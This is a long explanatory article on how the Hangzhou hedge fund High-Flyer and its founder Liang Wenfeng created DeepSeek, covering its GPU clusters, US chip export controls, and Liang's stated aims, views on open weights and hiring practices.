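# How DeepSeek began: High-Flyer, Liang Wenfeng and the founding of 2023

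## How did a Hangzhou hedge fund come to start an AI company?

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence (AI) company based in Hangzhou, in eastern China. Liang Wenfeng, an engineer who had made his money trading stocks, founded it in 2023 and paid for it through High-Flyer, the hedge fund he controls in the same city. DeepSeek builds large language models, which are neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next and can then answer questions and write code. Few people outside China had heard of it until January 2025, when its models set off a fall of nearly $1 trillion in the value of technology shares.

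A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to improve its predictions. This work runs on GPUs, chips that do many calculations in parallel, and a large model needs thousands of them. DeepSeek publishes its models with open weights, so anyone can download and run them, though Liang and the press usually call this "open source". Its declared goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of mental tasks people can. High-Flyer is a quantitative fund, which uses computer models rather than human managers to choose what it buys and sells.

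Liang seldom speaks in public, and the main record of the founding is still his first interview, *The Madness of High-Flyer*, which Yu Lili (2023) conducted for the Chinese outlet Waves. He was hiring at the time, so what he said about ideals may have been partly aimed at recruits.

### Liang before DeepSeek

Liang comes from Zhanjiang, a poor city on China's southern coast, where his father taught in an elementary school. He entered Zhejiang University, in Hangzhou, at 17, studied electronic engineering, and finished a master's degree in information and communication engineering there in 2010. His thesis was about tracking objects with a cheap camera. According to a Bloomberg profile that TechCentral carried in January 2025, he and two classmates began trading Chinese shares in 2008. Unlike the founders of most Chinese quantitative funds, none of the three had worked abroad or at a trading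 institution.

Accounts differ on what they did in those years. On its website, High-Flyer dates its first work on fully automated trading with machine learning to 2008. Bloomberg reports that the three tried discretionary trading, where a person picks each trade, and arbitrage, which exploits price gaps between related assets, and settled on a systematic method only in 2015. Both accounts can be true, since students can experiment with programs and still pick shares by hand. But the suggestion that an AI fund was already taking shape in 2008 comes from the company itself.

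After university, people around Liang took programming jobs at big companies. Yu writes that Liang instead shut himself away in a cheap rental in Chengdu, in western China, and tried to apply AI in one field after another, without success until he turned to finance. Yu does not name the other fields. A friend tried to recruit him for a team building flying machines in Shenzhen. Liang declined, and the friend later founded the drone maker DJI.

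By 2012 Liang was doing some recruiting himself. *梁文锋带飞同学* (2026), a profile of his university friends on the Chinese investment site 投资界, describes a Weibo thread from that August. Under a probability puzzle posted by Zheng Dawei, a fellow student, Liang asked him whether he had decided to go or stay. The site interprets this as an invitation to join the business Liang was planning. In 2013 Liang and Xu Jin, another Zhejiang University classmate, set up an investment company in Hangzhou and named it after the mathematician Carl Jacobi.

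High-Flyer came next. Sources date its founding to either 2015 or 2016 because it consists of more than one legal entity. Liang and his partners registered a company in Hangzhou in June 2015, then added a partnership in February 2016 with its legal address in Ningbo, a city in the same province.

### How the fund used AI

In a speech at an industry awards event in August 2019, translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, Liang said that a program makes the decisions at a quantitative fund, so the "portfolio manager" is in effect a cluster of servers. Using statistics doesn't make a fund quantitative, he explained, since many ordinary fund managers do that too, and many quantitative firms still place their orders by hand.

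Older programs of this kind use factors, which are measurable properties of a share, such as its recent price changes or trading volume, that help to predict its return. Researchers collect as many factors as they can, a linear model gives each one a weight and adds them up, and the fund buys the shares with the best totals. By 2017, Liang said, new factors had become very hard to find, and AI was gradually replacing the whole framework. A neural network can pick up relations that a weighted sum misses. For example, a jump in trading volume might be a good sign after a week of falling prices and a bad one after a week of rises. Lu Zhengzhe, High-Flyer's chief executive, said in 2020 that machine learning helped the firm find new factors and non-linear connections between them.

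According to High-Flyer's own timeline, on 21 October 2016 the firm began live trading on its first stock position generated by a deep-learning model, using GPUs for the calculation, and by the end of 2017 it was using AI in almost all its strategies. Bloomberg reports that the founders built machine learning into the firm's products slightly later, in 2018.

High-Flyer's returns attracted investors' money. In a 2020 brochure, the firm said its flagship product had beaten the CSI 500, a Chinese share index, by 120 percentage points over three years. Liang had told his audience in 2019 that the large Chinese quantitative firms managed 10 to 20 billion yuan each, and that a top domestic team should be able to manage 200 to 300 billion. Within two years, High-Flyer had grown much of the way towards that size. Bloomberg puts its assets in 2021 at more than 90 billion yuan. Yu puts them at over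 100 billion, and Eduardo Baptista of Reuters gives roughly the same figure, which he converts to $13.8 billion.

In December 2021, after record losses at some of its funds, High-Flyer published an apology telling investors, "We feel deeply guilty." The firm said its AI had chosen reasonable shares for the long run but had timed some trades badly and taken on more risk just as prices were swinging. It said it had also grown too fast, so its funds crowded into similar trades. More than 100 of its products had fallen by over 10%. High-Flyer stopped accepting new money and said it would shrink. Three months later, its head of marketing advised clients who could not bear large swings to withdraw their money.

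In April 2023 High-Flyer managed a little over 60 billion yuan, according to *Chinese Quant Hedge Fund High-Flyer Won't Use AGI to Trade Stocks* (Xu, 2023), a report for the news service Yicai. So its assets under management had already fallen by more than a third when it announced that it was going into AGI.

### The founding, from late 2022 to July 2023

High-Flyer had set up a separate AI company in 2019, and by 2021 it had built two GPU clusters, the second with about 10,000 chips. WIRED's *How Chinese AI Startup DeepSeek Made a Model that Rivals OpenAI* traces DeepSeek to this deep-learning branch of the fund, called Fire-Flyer. Liang told Yu that hiring for the new venture began at the end of 2022, when OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, was becoming popular.

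High-Flyer announced the plan in April 2023, in a post on its account on the messaging service WeChat. It said it would put its resources into AI "that benefits all of humanity", in Baptista's translation, and form an independent research group to "explore the essence of AGI". Yu dates the announcement to 11 April, while Xu, writing on 17 April, dates it to the 14th. Rumours spread that the fund would let AI trade its shares and that its managers would soon be out of work. Lu replied on his own WeChat page that AGI would not trade stocks because it was "much more useful and valuable" than that.

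In May 2023 the firm named the group DeepSeek. On 17 July the group became a registered company, Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research Co., Ltd. DeepSeek therefore dates from April, May or July, depending on which step counts as its founding.

Nearly everything DeepSeek had at the start came from High-Flyer. Liang told Yu that the fund had an adequate research budget and also gave hundreds of millions of yuan a year to charity, some of which it could redirect if necessary. High-Flyer also lent some staff to the new team, which was short of people. Liang had talked to venture capital firms too, but thought their money would be hard to get. Such investors want a product on the market soon and need an exit, meaning a sale or stock market listing that returns their money, while Liang wanted to do research first. He reckoned that the computing power and engineers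 he already had were half of what he needed.

It is unclear how much High-Flyer invested in DeepSeek, and Baptista could not establish the amount from the company's websites and posts. The money was enough to last three years, since DeepSeek opened its first outside funding round only in April 2026, according to *新股消息* (2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site 金融界.

Liang's control of High-Flyer mattered as much as its money. Chinese corporate records that Baptista consulted in early 2025 showed that Liang owned 55% of the fund and held 99% of the votes, with other executives of the fund holding the rest. He could therefore spend the firm's profits on research with no product in sight without having to persuade anyone, as an ordinary fund manager would have had to. He at first held 1% of DeepSeek in his own name, and a Ningbo partnership tied to the fund held the other 99%.

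### Curiosity or pressure?

Liang told Yu that he was motivated by curiosity about the limits of AI. If anyone insisted on a commercial reason, he said, he probably could not give one, because basic research pays so badly. He added that trading alone would have needed only a few GPUs.

The order of events mostly supports him. By his count, High-Flyer had 100 GPUs in 2015, 1,000 in 2019 and then 10,000, and it paid for the largest cluster in 2021, before the December apology. One of his business partners also told the *Financial Times* that when they first met, Liang was already talking about a 10,000-chip cluster "to train his own models" (repeated in Ma, 2025, *Meet the hedge fund manager who founded DeepSeek*, *Fortune*). Liang could not explain what it was for beyond saying that it would change the game, and the partner did not take him seriously. Hindsight may have shaped this memory,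 but it flatters neither Liang nor the partner, which makes it more credible.

One part of Liang's account fits less well with High-Flyer's timeline, which describes a bottleneck when the firm's trading models outgrew what a single machine could train and it needed computing on a larger scale. So at least some of the early growth in GPUs served the trading business, whatever else Liang had in mind.

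The rival explanation is regulation. High-Flyer came under additional regulatory pressure and "pivoted to align with" China's growing focus on advanced AI, writes Lazarus (2025), in *How DeepSeek’s millennial cofounder went from lowkey math geek*, also for *Fortune*. Lazarus names no particular rule and quotes nobody on the motive, and the best-known episodes come too late to have caused anything in April 2023:

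| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | High-Flyer apologises for losses and stops taking new money |
| January 2022 | It denies that quantitative funds caused a market fall |
| Late 2022 | Hiring for the language-model team begins |
| April 2023 | It announces the AGI research group |
| February 2024 | Regulators crack down on quantitative funds |
| October 2024 | It closes its market-neutral products |

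The February 2024 crackdown coincided with heavy losses among these funds. High-Flyer's had lost an average of 9.5% since the start of that year, according to a press report reproduced in *CEO of DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer Quant, spoke in 2020*, from the newsletter Pekingnology. But by then DeepSeek had been a registered company for seven months and had released its first models. High-Flyer gave up its market-neutral products a year and a half after the announcement, after a sudden rally had hurt them. These products pair bets on rising shares with bets on falling ones, so that the general direction of the market should not matter.

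A weaker version of the argument still holds. *How AI start-up DeepSeek upended industry assumptions and changed China's narrative*, by Jiang, Cao and colleagues, describes a trading business under "mounting regulatory pressure" in 2022. On 28 January of that year, High-Flyer felt obliged to publicly deny rumours that quantitative funds had coordinated a sell-off. So well before DeepSeek was founded, High-Flyer had lost money, closed to new investors and come under suspicion over falling share prices. It had good engineers but not much room to grow. Liang came close to conceding this when Yu suggested that a fund might talk up AI just to attract attention to its real business. He replied that High-Flyer was no longer raising much money from the public anyway. He meant this as proof of sincerity, but it also implies that the firm had reason to look for something else to do.

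ChatGPT probably best explains the timing. It was new, and Liang himself dates the hiring from its success, whereas he had been interested in AI since university and the fund's troubles were more than a year old. Most likely, the fund already had a surplus of idle chips and engineers by the end of 2021, and ChatGPT's success led Liang to start a company with them. Regulation may have made the trading business less attractive, but it probably did no more than that.

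Caixin's *In Depth* (2025) reports that other Chinese quantitative funds, including Ubiquant and Renaissance Era, have also invested heavily in AI, and that such funds have filled a gap left by venture investors who prefer simple business models. AI is a natural fit for these firms, which already employ mathematicians and programmers and run heavy computation. But their investments do not help decide between the two explanations, because all these funds worked under the same regulators, and Ubiquant's paper reproducing a DeepSeek model dates from February 2025, when DeepSeek was already famous.

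### What Hangzhou contributed

Hangzhou's clearest contribution to the fund was Zhejiang University. According to 投资界, many of High-Flyer's early employees were Liang's classmates there or a year or two below him, and many had studied something other than finance. Zheng Dawei took a master's degree in computer science and worked as a software architect at an internet company's research institute. Li Huan, who had worked at Microsoft and Google, shared responsibility for AI at the fund with Zheng. Chen Zhe, a mathematics student, became the fund's chief strategist. Lu, the chief executive, did his undergraduate degree at the same university.

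Li, Zheng and Chen, the friends who built High-Flyer with Liang, also own part of DeepSeek. In October 2026 they together held about 9.5% of the company through a vehicle for senior people at High-Flyer and DeepSeek. That vehicle owned 49.8% of DeepSeek's largest shareholder, which owned 60.19% of DeepSeek.

High-Flyer has an office in the same building as DeepSeek, Baptista found, and it owns patents related to chip clusters for training AI models. DeepSeek has a base in Beijing as well as in Hangzhou.

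## Where did the chips come from, and was the stockpile foresight?

High-Flyer bought its GPUs gradually. Liang told Yu that the fund started with a single card and kept its machines in a commercial data centre until it had a few hundred. By 2019 it had about 1,000 cards, had outgrown commercial data centres and was building its own server rooms.

High-Flyer's first large cluster, Fire-Flyer 1, had about 1,100 GPUs and cost around 200 million yuan. In 2021 the firm built Fire-Flyer 2 with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100s, a chip released the year before. The second cluster cost 1 billion yuan, or about $155 million at the time, which was little more than half as much per GPU as the first. No more than five companies in China had over 10,000 GPUs in the spring of 2023, according to a count by the Chinese outlet Caijing Eleven that Yu cites.

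Liang said that electricity and maintenance cost only about 1% of the hardware price each year. DeepSeek's engineers later put the cluster's power use at a little over 3 megawatts, or about 26 million kilowatt-hours a year. At 0.6 yuan per kilowatt-hour, a plausible industrial price in China, electricity alone would cost 1.6% of the hardware price, so Liang's estimate was a little low.

### How Fire-Flyer 2 works

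The engineers described the cluster three years after High-Flyer built it. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (An, Bi and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the DGX-A100, Nvidia's own server for the same chip. Liang is a co-author.

In a DGX, fast connections called NVLink join all eight GPUs directly to each other. High-Flyer instead bought A100s as cards that plug into an ordinary server's standard PCIe slots, and put eight in each of about 1,250 servers.

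| | Fire-Flyer 2 | DGX-A100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit speed per GPU (trillion operations per second) | 220 | 263 |
| Relative performance | 83% | 100% |
| Relative price of a server | 60% | 100% |
| Performance for the price | 1.38 | 1 |
| Power per server | 2,500 watts | 4,200 watts |
| Network switches | 122 | 1,320 |
| Price of all servers (relative units) | 11,250 | 19,000 |
| Price of the network | 350 | 4,000 |
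| Total price | 11,600 | 23,000 |

The 1.38 is 0.83 divided by 0.60. The saving is larger for the whole cluster, where the total price falls by half. Almost a third of that saving comes from the network. A DGX has nine network adapters and a Fire-Flyer 2 server has one, so the DGX cluster needs many more switches.

However, the 83% overstates the cheaper design's performance. It measures how fast each GPU multiplies matrices on its own, which is most of the work in a neural network, but leaves out the time GPUs spend waiting for data from each other. A PCIe slot carries about 27 gigabytes per second each way, roughly a tenth of what NVLink carries in a DGX, and eight GPUs have to share one network adapter. The share of that 83% High-Flyer got in practice therefore depended on the job and on High-Flyer's software.

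With the switches High-Flyer used, a two-layer network can connect at most 800 machines. Rather than pay for a third layer, the engineers built two separate zones of about 600 GPU servers each, with only a few links between them. Their scheduling program allows at most one job at a time to run across both zones, and only one pair of servers in that job communicates between them. Each storage server has an adapter for each zone, so both zones can read the same data.

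The most important piece of in-house software is HFReduce. In the simplest kind of training, every GPU holds a copy of the model, works on its own share of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The GPUs then have to add up these changes so that all the copies stay identical. Nvidia's standard library passes the data from GPU to GPU around a ring, which uses up about twice as much of the PCIe capacity as HFReduce does. HFReduce works as follows:

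1. Each GPU copies its changes into the server's main memory.
2. The server's ordinary processor adds up the eight sets.
3. The servers combine their sums over the network.
4. The processor sends the total back to the GPUs.

The GPUs can keep calculating while this goes on. In tests on 16 to 1,440 GPUs, HFReduce moved 6.3 to 8.1 gigabytes per second between servers, compared with 1.6 to 4.8 for Nvidia's library.

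HaiScale, another program, splits models across GPUs and lets them exchange data while they calculate. 3FS is a file system that spreads data over 2,880 solid-state drives and can read 8 terabytes per second. It is fast enough for the engineers to save a training run every five minutes, so they lose at most five minutes of work when hardware fails.

All this suited the models of 2021. Popular image and text models then had fewer than a billion parameters (weights), so each fitted easily into the 40 gigabytes of memory on one card. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so a large language model with 13 billion parameters needs about 200 gigabytes, and engineers have to divide it among several GPUs. One way is to split each layer of the network, but the GPUs must then exchange partial results within every layer, and PCIe is too slow for that.

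The engineers therefore added NVLink bridges, which join the cards in pairs, while a DGX joins all eight. The bridges were also unreliable, and their errors made up 43% of all the GPU errors that An and colleagues logged over a year. Even with the bridges, adding more GPUs brought diminishing returns. When the team trained a 16-billion-parameter model, going from 40 GPUs to 320 gave 93% of the ideal speed-up, but going to 640 gave only 76%.

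### The American rules

The US had not yet restricted the A100 when High-Flyer built Fire-Flyer 2. The first restriction came on 26 August 2022, when the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the A100 or the new H100 to China. Nvidia disclosed this in a stock-market filing, which appears in Shacknews' *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements* (2022). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, announced the general rule on 7 October in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). Even if some of High-Flyer's cards arrived in early 2022, they came before both restrictions.

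Converge Digest (2022) reported that the August restriction also covered future Nvidia chips, but only those that roughly matched the A100 in both computing speed and the speed of their links to other chips. A chip of any computing speed was therefore allowed if its links were slow enough. Nvidia made the H800 to fit these limits. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a DeepSeek paper on its hardware, describes the H800 as an H100 with its NVLink speed cut from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second. The A100's NVLink speed is 600. The H800 is also slower at high-precision arithmetic, which language models hardly use.

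The US Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping link speed as a test, so that computing power alone could make a chip subject to a licence. It also added a test of performance density, meant to stop companies from buying larger numbers of smaller chips. Officials said the rule would cover the H800 and its predecessor, the A800, according to Export Compliance Daily. DeepSeek could therefore buy H800s lawfully from their launch in early 2023 until that autumn.

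DeepSeek's engineers already had practice with slow links, which they had accepted on Fire-Flyer 2 to save money. With the H800, they had no choice but to use them. When they trained DeepSeek-V3, their flagship model of December 2024, they avoided splitting layers between GPUs and limited how many servers each token's data had to reach. They also gave every server eight network adapters instead of one.

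### Was it foresight?

High-Flyer accumulated A100s before the export controls, so the usual description of them as a stockpile is correct about the dates. It is much less convincing about what Liang intended.

In May 2023, Yu asked Liang why the firm had had the foresight to stockpile 10,000 GPUs. Liang answered that it had happened gradually and mainly out of curiosity. His answer settles little by itself. The American export rules were seven months old by then, and a founder who was hiring might have liked to say he had seen them coming. But a Chinese buyer who still needed Nvidia's chips had good reason not to boast of stockpiling them in anticipation of American restrictions. Washington had also been cutting Huawei off from advanced chips since 2020, so a cautious buyer could have worried about being next.

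The hardware is better evidence, because High-Flyer chose it before there was any story about its foresight. An and colleagues write that they designed the cluster mainly for ordinary deep learning, and the cards they bought were good for small models and poor for large ones. If Liang had been sure in 2021 that he would soon train large language models, he would probably have paid for faster links. The engineers left room for NVLink bridges, which suggests they thought large models were possible but weren't counting on them.

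Liang did expect computing power in general to matter. He told Yu that GPT-3, the large language model OpenAI released in 2020, had made it clear that AI would need a lot of it. A business partner remembered him talking early on about a 10,000-chip cluster, which suggests the same expectation. Liang said that trading needed only a few of the cards, but the first other use he gave was a search for a "paradigm" that could describe the entire financial market, which reflected curiosity but was still close to the firm's business.

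The bet was also less risky than it looks, because High-Flyer could have resold the chips and recovered part of its money if the research had failed. Liang said Nvidia's cards were "hard currency" and that the firm had sold old ones second-hand without losing much.

Liang deserves credit for seeing that AI would need large amounts of computing power and for acting early. There is no good evidence that he foresaw the export controls, which made his A100s scarcer and more valuable after he had bought them. If High-Flyer did rush to buy chips ahead of a ban, it more likely did so with the H800s in 2023, when the industry already knew that Washington was restricting chip exports.

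### How many chips did DeepSeek have?

The published figures range from about 2,000 to 50,000, largely because they count different things.

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 A100s | An and colleagues | The whole of Fire-Flyer 2 |
| 2,048 H800s | *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* | The cluster that trained one model |
| About 50,000 Hopper GPUs | Patel and colleagues | Chips that DeepSeek and High-Flyer could use, with more on order |
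| 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwell GPUs | Unemployment Labs | Estimated size of one training run for a 2026 model |

The second figure comes from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which doesn't give the number of other chips DeepSeek had for experiments or for serving customers. Zhao and colleagues write that the network they designed for V3 could have held 16,384 GPUs, but they installed just over 2,000 because of "policy and regulatory constraints". That fits what Liang told Yu in a second interview in July 2024, that his problem was the bans on advanced chips, not money.

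The estimate of 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips comes from Dylan Patel, who runs the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. In late 2024 the newsletter ChinaTalk quoted it as his "best guess". In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) said they believed DeepSeek had access to about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. Most of the remaining 30,000 or so would have to be H20s, a much slower model that Nvidia made for China after the 2023 rule. They also said that the chips were in several places and that DeepSeek shared them with High-Flyer, which also used them for trading.

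Some people misread the estimate. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said on television that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s. heise's *DeepSeek* suggests that Wang may have confused the H100 with the whole Hopper family. By Nvidia's ratings, an H100 or H800 does about three times as much 16-bit arithmetic as an A100, and an H20 does about half as much as an A100. So Patel's mix would have had nearly eight times the computing power of Fire-Flyer 2, while 50,000 H100s would have had about sixteen times as much.

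Even the correct version is open to doubt. Patel and colleagues put the cost of the servers at about $1.6 billion, which according to heise covers 60,000 GPUs, presumably including the A100s. That is more than ten times what High-Flyer paid for Fire-Flyer 2, and nearly a fifth of all the money the fund was managing in April 2023, most of which belonged to its clients. The Patel team's other figure, over $500 million spent on GPUs, is easier to believe. The total could still be roughly right if DeepSeek rented many of the chips, since "access" doesn't require ownership.

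The 10,000 H100s matter most legally, because Nvidia had needed a licence to sell that chip to China since August 2022. The rules governed exports, so they did not cover renting H100s abroad. In June 2025 a senior US official told Reuters, anonymously, that DeepSeek had large volumes of H100s and had tried to get chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. Nvidia replied that, according to its own review, DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s, not H100s. Nvidia had an obvious interest in that answer, but the official offered no public proof. Two months earlier, the House select committee on China had said that DeepSeek reportedly used tens of thousands of chips that were "currently restricted". By then that description also fitted the A100s High-Flyer had bought in 2021, before they were restricted, which weakens the charge.

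In an unauthenticated transcript that leaked in July 2026, Liang says the company began with few GPUs. This is hard to reconcile with a cluster that only a handful of Chinese companies could match. He may have meant DeepSeek's own chips rather than the fund's, or been comparing the company with the largest AI companies, whose clusters by then had hundreds of thousands of GPUs.

The strongest evidence that DeepSeek has since obtained restricted chips came in November 2026, in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Blackwell is the generation after Hopper, and Nvidia needs a licence to export the relevant Blackwell chips to China. The method relies on the random numbers that fill a model's weights before training. A GPU divides the task of generating these numbers among its cores, so their pattern depends on how many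 cores it has, and traces of that pattern survive in the finished model. Unemployment Labs searched for the hardware that would reproduce those traces. DeepSeek-V3 matched Hopper, as DeepSeek had said, although the method can't tell an H800 from an H100. The two versions of DeepSeek-V4, released in April 2026, matched Blackwell. The method gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware.

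This makes it very likely that DeepSeek started training V4 on Blackwell chips, and it probably used them for the rest of the training too. It doesn't show whether DeepSeek owned or rented the chips, where they were, or whether anyone broke the law. DeepSeek may have obtained them through foreign subsidiaries. Stanciuc (2026) reported in June, in *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*, that US officials feared Chinese companies had obtained Blackwell chips that way, and that the government had issued new guidance to stop it.

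## What does Liang Wenfeng want, whom did he hire, and has he kept to his word?

The fullest record of what Liang wants comes from three long conversations. Yu interviewed him for Waves in May 2023 and again in July 2024, when DeepSeek-V2, a cheap and capable language model, had just started a price war in China. The third is a four-hour video call with investors in May 2026. A transcript of the call spread on the Chinese internet that July, but DeepSeek has not confirmed that it is genuine.

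The transcript is probably genuine. Fan and Li reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* (2026) that DeepSeek told would-be investors it was suspending its second funding round days after the transcript went viral. If the transcript were forged, the company could have said so. One of the numbers in it is also close to a figure reported later. In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek prices its API, the paid connection through which other programs use its models, to earn back the cost of the servers in ten months, which he equates with charging about six times cost. In August, after the leak, the financial site 华尔街见闻 reported a gross margin of 82.9% on the API, which means prices of about 5.8 times cost. But DeepSeek had published a similar figure in early 2025, so a forger could have guessed it.

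The exact wording is less reliable, because the text looks like the output of speech-recognition software. In the partial English translation by Momentum Works (2026), a newsletter on Asia's digital economy, Liang wants to solve continual learning before "general intelligence", which he says would take too much data and labour to build by hand. Earlier in the call he gives the same reason for leaving robots until last, so he probably meant robots here too.

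### The road to AGI

In 2023 Liang told Yu that DeepSeek was testing a conjecture that human thinking may be a process in language, and that people who believe they are thinking may be "weaving language" in their heads. If so, a machine that masters language might come to think as people do. The conjecture is doubtful as an account of the brain, since some people who lose most of their language after a stroke can still do arithmetic or play chess. But DeepSeek's plan didn't depend on it, because language models could lead to AGI even if people think in some other way. Liang said only that they were probably a necessary step.

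A year later he told Yu that AGI might be two, five or ten years away. He called mathematics and code natural testing grounds for it because, as in the game of Go, a computer can check the result, so a model can improve by practising on its own. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, supported his view. It learned largely by repeatedly attempting problems and receiving a reward for correct answers, according to 字母AI's article on Liang's approach to talent, *华为天才少年与DeepSeek冲突背后，梁文锋的人才观是什么？* (2026).

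By May 2026 he had a more definite plan. Given clear instructions and the full context, he told investors, AI already outperforms people. It still can't replace an employee, because nobody can write down everything an employee knows. Someone who has been at a company for two months can respond to "fetch Xiao Wang" without further help. A model needs to be told who Xiao Wang is, where he sits and how to approach him. Liang therefore wants to solve three problems in this order:

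1. Continual learning, so that a model keeps learning on the job as a new employee does.
2. Self-improvement, so that a model can develop its own next version.
3. Robots, so that AI can do housework and care for the elderly.

The order is meant to save work. A model that learns continually would speed up DeepSeek's research, and a model that can do research could then do much of the work on robots. Liang expects progress to be gradual but to speed up as AI increasingly helps with AI research. He leaves out video generation, which he considers a good business that does nothing for intelligence. At least for now, he also leaves out world models, which are systems that learn to simulate how their surroundings behave.

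The plan's weak point is its first step, continual learning. Liang admitted that nobody had found a method that works and that DeepSeek had only promising ideas. He gave no date for it. He said the search needs few GPUs, and his staff call it a lucky dip because anyone can try and nobody knows who will succeed. Meanwhile, about half of DeepSeek's core researchers were labelling data, preparing examples for models to learn from. So people thought about the most original part of the plan in their spare hours, and much of the daily work was the same as at other AI companies.

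### Silence about the dangers

DeepSeek's mission statement is only about "unraveling the mystery of AGI with curiosity". When ChinaTalk translated the 2024 interview, it pointed out that the statement mentions neither safety nor the stakes for humanity. In August 2026, the newsletter's *The DeepSeek Thesis* found that the dangers of AGI never come up in the four hours covered by the leaked transcript.

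In the transcript, the greatest risk Liang sees is that his staff might leave. He treats hallucination in models as a product problem and not a priority. When he describes AI that builds its own successor, he talks about faster research but not about how people would keep control of it.

This doesn't prove that he is unconcerned, since Yu asked him about business and innovation, and the investors asked about chips, data and profits. But Liang chose the subjects of his long opening talk himself, and it covered pricing, video generation and the career of Jack Welch, a former head of General Electric.

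The only social danger Liang addresses is concentration. In 2023 he said he wanted even small apps to have cheap access to large models, so that a few companies would not monopolise the technology. In 2026 he argued that a company hoping to capture 5% of the world's output would lose to one content with 1%. Both remarks are about who benefits from AI, and neither addresses misuse. Open weights make misuse harder to stop, because DeepSeek cannot take back a model that people have already downloaded.

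### Why give the models away?

In 2024 Liang defended open source by arguing that the company's lasting advantage is a team that has learned how to innovate. He told Yu that secrecy protects a lead only briefly, and that even OpenAI cannot prevent others from catching up. He also said that the company loses nothing by publishing, and that openness helps it recruit engineers, who are proud when others build on their work.

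In the 2026 transcript, Liang adds a commercial argument. Other companies can sell access to an open model, so a developer that charges a hundred times its costs will lose customers to cheaper hosts. Liang says DeepSeek is safe charging six times its costs, because other hosts can't run its models as cheaply.

The argument works only while DeepSeek keeps that cost advantage, and Liang says he would gladly explain to competitors, including Alibaba, how to reproduce its work. He is betting that most of them won't make the effort. The generous margin also counts only the cost of servers, not research and salaries. From January to July 2026, DeepSeek lost 715 million yuan on revenue of 475 million yuan (about $70 million), according to press reports cited in 腾讯科技's *DeepSeek科创板IPO加速，中信或为辅导机构* (2026). In May, Liang had thought business customers could bring in a few hundred million dollars for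 the year.

Liang has so far kept his promise not to go closed. ChinaTalk wrote in August 2026 that all DeepSeek's models since R1 had come out under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the software without paying for it. But Liang's wording has weakened. In 2024 he said, "We will not change to closed source." In the transcript he says that DeepSeek will stay open and that its strongest model will probably be open too, because he sees no benefit in closing it, though he could come to see one.

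### Two accounts of China's problem

Liang told Yu in 2024 that the real difference between American and Chinese AI was originality versus imitation, not the year or two by which people often said China was behind. He said Chinese companies were used to waiting for better technology from abroad and then building applications with it. They had enough capital, but lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented people. He estimated that the best Chinese developers needed four times as much computing power for the same result: twice as much because of weaker model designs and training, and twice as much again because they used data less efficiently.

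By 2026 he had almost reversed this diagnosis. In the transcript, he attributes the gap with the United States to resources, above all chips. He says even the difference in talent follows from the difference in resources, because researchers with fewer chips can run fewer experiments. DeepSeek's success may have changed his mind, since V2 and R1 had shown that a Chinese team could produce original designs. He was also speaking to people whose money he planned to spend on chips. His earlier diagnosis explains DeepSeek's first two years better, because the company got further than better-funded Chinese rivals that could also buy chips.

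His hopes for China have changed too. In 2024 he wanted it to contribute ideas at the frontier. In 2026 he expected it to become the largest and cheapest producer of AI, as it had become in other industries. He also told investors that DeepSeek was buying Huawei's chips mainly to support a domestic alternative to Nvidia. Unlike the big internet companies, he said, DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips", in ChinaTalk's translation. He doesn't say which rules he means, but if the transcript is genuine, this is the closest he has come to an admission.

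### Ability over experience

Liang told Yu in 2023 that High-Flyer hired for ability rather than experience, and filled its core technical jobs mainly with new graduates and people a year or two out of university. He accepted that experienced people are the right choice for a short-term goal. But he argued that they tend to say immediately how something should be done, while beginners have to try repeatedly and may find a solution that better suits the present situation.

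His example was the fund's two main salespeople. One had traded in German machinery and the other had written software for a brokerage. They achieved nothing in their first year and began to succeed in the second. High-Flyer could wait because it set no sales targets. The rule therefore works only if the employer has enough patience and money to let beginners fail for a year.

Liang applied the same rule at DeepSeek. He said the V2 team consisted mostly of new graduates from top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year and a few people who had graduated slightly earlier. None had returned from overseas. Managers did not assign roles in advance, and researchers could use the GPUs without asking for approval. Latent attention, the memory-saving method behind V2, began as one young researcher's idea. DeepSeek then formed a team to develop it, which took months to make it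 work.

High-Flyer had hired beginners for years before 2023, so Liang did not invent the rule to excuse a shortage of experienced applicants at DeepSeek. But DeepSeek may not have had much choice about whom it hired, because few experienced researchers would have left OpenAI or a Chinese internet giant that year for an unknown company owned by a hedge fund.

*A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (2025), by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, is the best independent check. It traced the careers of more than 200 researchers credited on five DeepSeek papers. More than half had never left China to study or work, which supports Liang's view that China could supply the talent. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, though some of them could have stayed only briefly. His statement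 about the V2 team therefore doesn't hold for DeepSeek's researchers in general.

Liang was being falsely modest when he later described his staff as a random group of ordinary people. 字母AI reports that applicants go through more than six rounds of interviews, in which they write code on the spot, reproduce published research and answer questions about their own papers until they run out of answers.

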